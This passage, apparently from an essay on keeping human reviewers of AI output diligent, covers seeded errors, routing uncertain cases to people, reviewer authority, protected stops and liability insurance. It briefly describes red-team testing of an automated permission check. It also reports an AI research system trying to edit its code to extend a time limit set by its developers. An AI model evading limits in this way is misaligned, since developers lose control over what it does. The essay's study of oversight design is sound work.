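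Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. That would describe the whole system but reveal little about the reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. If flagged transcripts with planted flaws were as likely as other flagged transcripts to reach a person, only about one in 2,000 would test a reviewer. A company that wants to know how well its reviewers check has to put transcripts with planted flaws directly into the pile they read.

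### How reviewers respond

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected images, and the ratings imply that about a third of such images show a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 8 per cent of the images projected onto bags and 65 per cent of those projected onto loose items in a tray.

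Suppose the clerk can recognise half the seeds at a glance and correct them with almost no effort. The remaining seeds make up about 2.6 per cent of the payments that look ordinary to her, so her effort on ordinary payments falls from 0.5 to 0.26. Her recorded catch rate for seeds rises to 63 per cent, while she catches only 26 per cent of real errors. Yin and colleagues show that the incentive survives as long as she thinks an ordinary-looking item could be a seed. To keep the incentive strong, the company could mix its seeds with real past errors, ask experienced clerks to pick out the fakes, and discard the ones they identify.

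A second danger is that reviewers look only for the errors the company plants. When Becker and colleagues asked students to search for both Ts and Os, the extra screens helped mainly with the letter that appeared on them more often. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which water bottles that appeared often did not help people find rare guns. A clerk who keeps finding altered account numbers may likewise stop looking for duplicate invoices.

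The company can choose which errors to seed by how much damage each kind would do, change the mix without notice, and keep some kinds in reserve. Apollo Research held some attacks back when it tested Anthropic's auto mode. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen and so couldn't have prepared for individually. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

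Reviewers may also resent being tested. If 5 per cent of the clerk's payments contain seeded errors and 0.1 per cent contain real ones, about 49 out of every 50 errors in her queue are fake. She could start to feel that her job is a game, or that her manager is trying to trap her. Her annoyance might weaken the pride that used to make her check.

The arithmetic is more favourable than it was for accuracy pay. If pride alone gives her an effort of 0.1, seeds raise it to 0.6, and it would still be 0.5 if the scheme destroyed her pride completely. But in that case she would make no effort if the company later dropped the scheme. The company can reduce resentment by telling reviewers that the seeds exist, revealing each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, and using the results for bonuses but not for dismissals. People can even welcome the feedback in a job where they seldom find out whether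 they were right.

### Seeds in live systems

When the clerk misses a seeded error, she approves a wrong payment. Ten seeds a day add up to 2,500 a year, and if she catches half, she approves the other 1,250. If the system meant to intercept approved seeds fails once in a thousand times, the company sends out about one of these payments a year.

Good design can make such a failure harmless. The altered bank account could belong to the company, so that a payment reviewers miss comes back to it. A seeded error can also exist only as text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment. Evans and colleagues gave their old mammograms fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report.

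Seeded errors can also worry suppliers, because a conscientious clerk who doubts a seeded payment may telephone the supplier about a fraud that never happened. The company should tell the clerk that the payment is a test before she calls, perhaps when she first marks it as doubtful. It must also guard the list of seeded errors, because a thief who could mark a real fraud as a test could get clerks to ignore it.

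### Errors that nobody has planted

Organisations can only seed errors that someone has thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing research are likely to make mistakes unlike those people make, and that reviewers may struggle to spot them. A reviewer could therefore score well on every familiar kind of seeded error and still miss most of a new model's mistakes.

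Reusing past mistakes has a related flaw, because a company's archive contains only the mistakes that somebody caught. Suppose half the AI's errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. They catch 50 per cent of errors overall, but nine-tenths of the errors in the archive are easy ones. If the company draws its seeds from the archive, reviewers will catch 82 per cent of those seeds.

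Random rechecks can fill part of this gap. A second person checks a random sample of the payments the clerk has approved, each from scratch and without looking for any particular kind of error. Pay based on these rechecks can't sustain effort when errors are rare, but the rechecks can find unfamiliar errors, which the company can then use as seeds.

Random checks find errors slowly when the AI is good. If the AI got 0.1 per cent of payments wrong, the second person would have to recheck a thousand payments on average to find one error, even if the clerk caught none. If 3,000 rechecks found no errors, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one approved payment in a thousand was wrong. At two minutes each, those rechecks would take 100 hours, and the conclusion would hold only if the person rechecking could recognise the new kind of error.

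### Who sets the rate and reads the results

Managers have reasons to let a seeding scheme fade. If the clerks' manager quietly cuts the share of seeds from 5 to 1 per cent, he saves money at once. The clerks will keep up their effort until they notice, and then it will fall from 0.5 to 0.1. By then, he will have too few seeds to measure the fall precisely. He may also prefer not to know, because if records showed that his clerks catch 30 per cent of errors, he would have to act or explain after the next fraud why he didn't.

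Results can also go unused even when nobody wants to hide them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required airports to report their threat-projection results to a national database. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, looked at six years of this reporting. The reporting was incomplete every year because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads, according to HSToday. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results and that the TSA analyse them nationally. The TSA agreed, and GAO lists the reporting recommendation as implemented.

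In 2019 GAO found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests chose scenarios largely by professional judgement rather than by using the agency's own assessment of the threats.

The best protection is to take decisions about seeding away from whoever is responsible for the queue. The payments company's board could fix the share of seeds for a year and have someone outside the payments office plant them. The reports it receives should give the number of seeds as well as the catch rate, so that any cut in seeding would be obvious. A regulator can go further. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the assessors know but the laboratory doesn't, or face sanctions. They want AI companies to report how many seeded flaws go undetected, and independent assessors to examine the figures.

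### Estimating a catch rate

Suppose the company plants 40 seeds and the clerk catches 12. The estimate of her catch rate is 30 per cent, but 40 seeds is a small sample. If *f* is the share caught, *n* the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96, Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval of

*[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*,

or roughly 18 to 45 per cent. The table shows how the interval narrows with more seeds, if she keeps catching 30 per cent.

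| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval | Working days at ten seeds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 18–45% | 4 |
| 160 | 48 | 23–38% | 16 |
| 400 | 120 | 26–35% | 40 |

If a manager ranked his clerks after one week, the ranking would mostly reflect luck. An AI company whose staff read only 50 transcripts a week would need 20 weeks, at two seeds a week, to reach even the 40 seeds in the first row.

The company can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the clerk missed. If the clerk stopped six real errors in a month and catches 30 per cent, there were probably about 20, and 14 got through. With a catch rate of 45 per cent, about 7 would have got through, and with 18 per cent, about 27. The number stopped in any month also depends partly on luck, which adds further uncertainty, and the calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. Gan and Gan (2026),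 in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, stress that a test only measures how well people detect the kinds of error it contains.

They also recommend recording false alarms. Their measure of skill, which comes from signal detection theory, combines the catch rate with the rate of false stops:

*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)*,

where *z* now converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who catches 50 per cent of errors and wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound items has a *d′* of about 1.64. So does someone who catches 79 per cent and wrongly stops 20 per cent. The second reviewer isn't more skilled, only more willing to stop things. With 100 wrong and 100 sound cases, the standard error of *d′* in Gan and Gan's example is about 0.25, so a test of that size can detect a large difference in skill but not a small one.

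The company could also use seeds to test whether poor checking comes from weak incentives. It could double the bonus for a randomly chosen half of its clerks for a month and leave everyone's workload unchanged. If the larger bonus raised the catch rate from 30 to 50 per cent, the company would need about 93 seeds in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more if clerks differ a lot from one another. If the catch rate didn't change, the clerks would probably need more time, better information or training on fraud.

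## Pay, authority, liability and the choice of what to review

Seeded errors give the clerk a reason to check, but they don't shorten her queue or protect her when she holds up a payment. An organisation can also change which cases reach her, whose decision counts, how her manager judges her and who is liable when she misses something.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Many AI systems can estimate the probability that each of their answers is correct. If those estimates are reliable, the payments company can release the proposals most likely to be correct and send the clerk the rest. Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 payments over ten weeks and gets 10 wrong, and 8 of those errors are among the 1,000 proposals it marks as uncertain. The clerk now has 20 proposals a day, which take 40 minutes in total to check properly, and the error rate in her queue rises from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent. In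 the earlier dollar example, the reward needed to make her catch half the errors falls from 500 to 62.50 dollars per correct output, and the company pays it on a tenth as many items.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this approach on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of how likely it was to be true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements rated 70 per cent likely to be true were true. Participants could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a further 20 dollars.

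People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 per cent chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent chance. At 50 per cent, where following the AI was no better than tossing a coin, people were right 62 per cent of the time. But when the AI's estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they were right less often than if they had followed it.

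Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on about 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, with automated statements counted as zero.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
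| AI when confident; otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident; otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Dividing the cases gave the best accuracy and took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because an uncertain estimate contains little information.

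Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people did badly on the cases where the AI was confident mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much, rather than because they put in less effort. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2. A bonus for effort might therefore have achieved little, whereas taking those cases away from people solved the problem whatever its cause.

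In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with internet access, Sol was right 86.4 per cent of the time. The researchers predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent if people made every decision with Sol's help, and rise only to 86.7 per cent if people decided just the 13.9 per cent of cases where they are expected to do better than Sol. This assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

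### When the AI is confident and wrong

Under selective review, nobody checks the errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the payments example, two of the ten errors go through unreviewed. Selective review may still be the better choice. If the clerk catches 90 per cent of the eight errors in her short queue, she stops about seven of the ten. She would need to catch 72 per cent of the errors in the full queue to do as well.

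Fraud makes the objection more serious, because a thief will try to make the AI confident, for instance by copying a familiar supplier's invoices. The AI's confidence may also become unreliable when the company installs a new model or starts buying from a new country. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust GPT-4o's estimates because they had labels for about 42,000 statements. The company has to get its labels by rechecking random payments. With two errors in 9,000 confident payments, it would take 4,500 rechecks on average to find one.

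Choosing cases by expected loss is safer than choosing them by confidence alone. Suppose a full check costs the company 50 cents. If the AI system is confident about a 100,000 dollar payment and has a 0.02 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected loss is about 20 dollars, so the clerk should check it. If the system is uncertain about a 50 dollar payment and the expected loss is 40 cents, a full check isn't worth the cost.

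### Plans for people, actions for software

With AI agents, a company can have people review the plan and let software check the individual actions. Claude Code's users already reject far more plans than commands. Reviewers also see the plan before the agent has done any work, when it is easy to change.

But an agent can depart from a plan that looked sensible. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who had approved the experiment's plan would have had no warning. The automated check has to catch such departures, and a person should see the plan again when it changes.

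Some programmers already decide what to review based on what could go wrong. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic's customers about the automated check that replaces most permission prompts. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses this check for all his coding, but reviews each of Claude's responses to colleagues' code changes before it goes out. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent can change live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic chose these success stories for its own marketing, so they show that users can divide the work this way, but not how many manage it or how many errors they catch.

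### Giving the reviewer the final decision

A reviewer has more reason to investigate if her findings will change what happens. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this with a principal who has to give the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants. The person can discover which option is better, but only by making an effort, and she makes less effort when the AI has the final say because her discovery may change nothing. If she has the final say, she can act on what she learns, but she can also choose the option that suits her rather than the principal.

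Suppose the clerk investigates payments of which 20 per cent are wrong, and each error she prevents is worth 3 dollars to her. Let *a* be the chance that the company acts on what she finds. Her effort is then

*e = pRa*,

and the share of errors that she actually stops is *e* times *a*, or

*pRa²*.

If the reviewer has the final say, *a* is 1 and she stops 60 per cent of the errors. If she can only advise, and the company takes her advice 40 per cent of the time, she stops under 10 per cent, because she finds fewer errors and the company ignores most of those she finds.

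If a wrong payment costs 1,000 dollars, giving the reviewer the final say prevents about 100,000 dollars more in losses for every 1,000 wrong payments. The company should keep the final say only if she would do more damage than that by acting in her own interest, for instance by releasing doubtful payments to avoid complaints. Authority therefore works best together with some change to the consequences she faces for stopping a payment. She must also be able to use that authority in practice. According to STAT, naviHealth's case managers risked their jobs if they departed from the algorithm too often, whatever their formal powers.

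The principal's other way to get more effort in that model is to use a less reliable AI, but this does a lot of harm if the AI also handles cases nobody reviews. Hiding a good AI's answer is less drastic, but in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment it reduced people's accuracy from 72.3 to 68.9 per cent, even though they spent 3.7 seconds longer on each statement. People had the final say whether or not they saw the AI's answer, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of authority.

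### Judging how people decide

The clerk's manager can judge her by whether the payments she approved were right, which psychologists call outcome accountability, or ask her to explain how she reached her decisions, which they call process accountability. Outcomes become less informative as errors become rarer. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a clerk who approves everything will be right 999 times. The clerk's method remains just as informative, provided someone can find out what it was.

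Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many studies of when having to answer for a judgement reduces bias, has no effect or makes the bias worse. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory experiments have tended to favour holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. People who expected to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, gave more realistic probabilities and were less inclined to keep spending on a failing project. One possible reason is that telling people to be accurate doesn't tell them how, and pressure to get results can make their thinking more rigid.

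Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to ordinary workplaces. Participants in most of the experiments didn't know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to prepare for any reasonable question. Employees usually know, so they can follow the approved steps even when those steps are poor. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. Participants who had to explain their methods usually expected an interview, which suggests that someone valued their opinion, while some of those judged on results received only a bonus.

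In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, they must respect the audience but not know its views, and they must not feel pressed to defend what they said or did earlier.

Individual experiments have given mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks but not in complex ones, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. The clerk's work includes both, since comparing two account numbers is simple, but judging a new account is complex because it may be harmless for one supplier and alarming for another. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the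 judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, asked people to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials and found no effect on their accuracy or their approach to the task.

In a ten-month forecasting tournament that began in August 2014, people judged on results produced better averaged forecasts than people judged on method. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to answer for their accuracy, their methods or both, and asked them about events such as missile tests and annexations. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), the averaged forecasts scored 0.28 for the accuracy group, 0.33 for the method group and 0.30 for the group judged on both. But these forecasters learned the outcome of a question about three times a month. A clerk who checks an AI system's output may wait months to learn of a single missed error, so judging her by results would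 give her much less to learn from.

A company could meet most of Tetlock's conditions cheaply. Each week an experienced clerk from another office would pick three of the reviewer's 1,000 decisions at random, open the files with her and ask what she looked at and why. She would know this was coming, but not which files the colleague would pick or what the colleague thought of them. They would talk in person so that she couldn't have a chatbot answer for her. A reviewer who skips every check will struggle to explain any of the three decisions. One who skips a tenth of her checks has a 73 per cent chance that none of the skipped ones comes up in a given week, and a 28 per cent chance that none does in a month. The conversations therefore expose general neglect much faster than occasional lapses. Like any other form of process accountability, they can also drift into a recital of the approved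 steps.

### Stops that carry no penalty

Even a careful reviewer will let doubtful payments through if stopping them gets her into trouble. Under a protected-stop rule, nobody may hold a stop against her if she gave a sensible reason, even if the payment turns out to be fine.

In the earlier example, a false stop brought the clerk 1 unit of trouble and a miss brought her 2 on average, so she held a payment only when the chance of harm was above 33 per cent. If the rule removes her manager's complaints but leaves the angry supplier and the impatient colleague, it might halve the trouble from a false stop. She would then hold payments with more than a 20 per cent chance of harm, still far above the company's threshold of 0.2 per cent. If someone else also took the supplier's call and the stop didn't count against her targets, the trouble might fall to 0.1 units and her threshold to about 5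 per cent.

Car factories that follow Toyota's methods have long had a version of this. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches a set point. The worker doesn't have to be certain, and someone more senior takes over the decision. A 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky reported that workers pulled the cord about a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. People evidently use such a system when pulling the cord is routine and help arrives at once.

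Formal permission isn't enough by itself. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop unsafe work before the explosion that killed 11 people in April 2010. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported that, in a survey of the crew a few weeks before it, 46 per cent said some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey shows that people can fear the consequences of using a right they have on paper, though it doesn't prove that fear kept anyone silent on the night of the explosion.

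Protected stops waste time, because most will turn out to be unnecessary. The company can limit this by copying the team leader's role. If an experienced colleague can settle most doubts in five minutes, a false stop no longer means a day's delay and an annoyed supplier. Asking the clerk for a reason also prevents them from avoiding all risk by stopping everything.

### Staff who report failures

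Sometimes the oversight itself fails. A clerk may discover that managers waive checks whenever the queue is long, or a safety researcher may find that a developer has left a dangerous result out of its report. Neither can fix the problem by stopping a single action, and reporting it can end their career.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing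 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act doesn't protect an engineer on a product team who finds the same problem, or a contractor who reviews outputs, though other laws may.

The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach by extending the general whistleblowing directive, which also protects contractors and job applicants, to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection is of limited use for human oversight for now, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

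Whistleblower protection laws reduce what people lose by reporting problems, but they give a safety team little to gain from it. They are also hard to enforce against a manager who stays polite but stops inviting the whistleblower to meetings. They probably work best for serious failures, where someone already wants to speak up and mainly fears being fired.

### Time and variety in the job

Output targets draw effort away from checking, so a company can set aside time for review. The clerk might spend the hour from nine to ten on the day's 20 riskiest payments, with no queries to answer and no target for how many she clears. At 15 dollars an hour, this costs 75 cents a payment. Checking then doesn't compete with her other work, and she does it before she is tired. She could still neglect the checks, so the company also needs to measure her checking, for example by the share of seeded errors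 she catches.

Rotation addresses fatigue and the slow loss of skill. If fatigue is part of the reason Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, shorter turns would help. A clerk who also processes payments by hand one day a fortnight would stay practised at the work she checks, though this would take a tenth of her time. Moving people between teams makes cosy arrangements harder to sustain, but it takes them away from the suppliers and systems they know best.

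Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what makes the job of overseeing AI bearable. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to use what they had learned of the AI's weaknesses to look for unfairly awarded points, or to make sure that borderline students got a fair grade. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution to the result and contact with other reviewers.

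Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to research on what keeps people motivated at work. In the effort model, a more meaningful job would raise *h*, the effort that comes from pride in checking. Because *h* doesn't fall as errors become rare, job design is attractive for reviewers of a very reliable AI. But the workshops collected opinions and design ideas, and didn't measure whether people catch more errors in a better-designed job.

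### Liability and insurance

All these designs cost money, and a company has little reason to pay for them if most of the harm falls on others. Liability law can make it pay for more of that harm, but only if the injured person discovers the error and proves who was responsible. If claims succeed for only one error in twenty, the company bears on average $500 of the $10,000 cost of a missed error. In the earlier example, bearing that share halved the effort the company wanted. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a $50 million claim has limited effect on a business worth $5 million.

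Insurance makes sure there is money for the victims, but full cover can make a company careless if the premium doesn't depend on how carefully its clerks check. The economist Mark Pauly described this problem in 1968, and in 1979 Steven Shavell analysed the usual remedy of insuring only part of the loss.

Suppose the company is liable for every miss and its policy leaves it to pay the first *d* dollars of each loss. The effort that serves the company is then

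*e = pd*.

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a deductible of 200 dollars leads to an effort of 0.2, while one of 1,000 dollars is enough for full checks. If the AI improves and the error rate falls to 0.01 per cent, the deductible has to rise to 10,000 dollars to keep full checks worthwhile. That is the whole loss, so the company would have no insurance left. A deductible has the same problem as pay for accuracy, because both incentives weaken as errors become rarer.

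An insurer that can see the checking could cover the whole loss without making the company less careful. It could test the clerks with planted errors, inspect a sample of files and set the premium by the results. If the expected loss is 10 dollars a payment without checks and close to zero with them, full checks costing 50 cents a payment could cut the premium by almost 10 dollars a payment. But inspections cost money, and a company might check carefully only while the inspector is there.

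*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) applies a similar idea to professional firms that rely on AI. When a machine can write a fluent report, clients can't tell from the report whether the firm still employs people who could catch the machine's mistakes. The firm can signal that it does by promising to pay damages for errors that get through, since a skilled firm expects to pay less often than an unskilled one. If an insurer covers most of the damages without checking the firm's skills, an unskilled firm can make the same promise almost as cheaply as a skilled one.

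In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which one such promise can distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones is at most proportional to

*W + (1 + λ)qK*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the most the insurer can pay, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up and *q* is the chance that its audit reveals how skilled the firm is. Take a firm with 1 million dollars, an insurer with 9 million and no mark-up. Without audits, the total is 1 million, as if the insurer weren't there. If audits succeed half the time it is 5.5 million, and if they always succeed it is 10 million. Insurance without audits also reduces the firm's reward for keeping its staff's skills up.

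The question is practical because insurers began offering AI liability policies with limits of tens of millions of dollars in 2025 and 2026, while some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. But Bauer offers a theory without evidence of how insurers or their customers behave, and works for a compliance company, which could gain if insurers demanded more audits. The benefit of inspection is also limited in the model, because clients who learn the audit results no longer need to judge the firm's skill by its promise.

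### Which design fits which problem

An organisation will usually need more than one of these designs, because a clerk with a short queue can still fear the consequences of a stop. The table includes seeded errors and centrally paid auditors for comparison.

| Incentive problem | Design | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks rarely find an error | Seeded errors with a bonus | Field tests of detection; simulations of the bonus | Reviewers may learn to spot the seeds |
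| Too many cases for careful checks | Send people uncertain or costly cases | Agarwal and colleagues' experiment | Nobody sees most confident errors |
| Findings may change nothing | Give the reviewer the final decision | Theory | Reviewers may decide to suit themselves |
| Results say little about effort | Ask how the reviewer decided | Mixed laboratory and field results | Recital of approved steps |
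| Stops bring more trouble than misses | Protected stops | Factory practice; failures on an oil rig | Informal penalties remain |
| Output targets crowd out checking | Separate review time without targets | Theory; workshops by Faas and colleagues | Effort in that time is still hidden |
| Auditors depend on those they audit | Random assignment and central pay | Randomised trial in Gujarat | New auditors of auditors may collude |
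| Others bear most of the harm | Liability, with insurers that inspect | Established theory | Cover without inspection weakens care |
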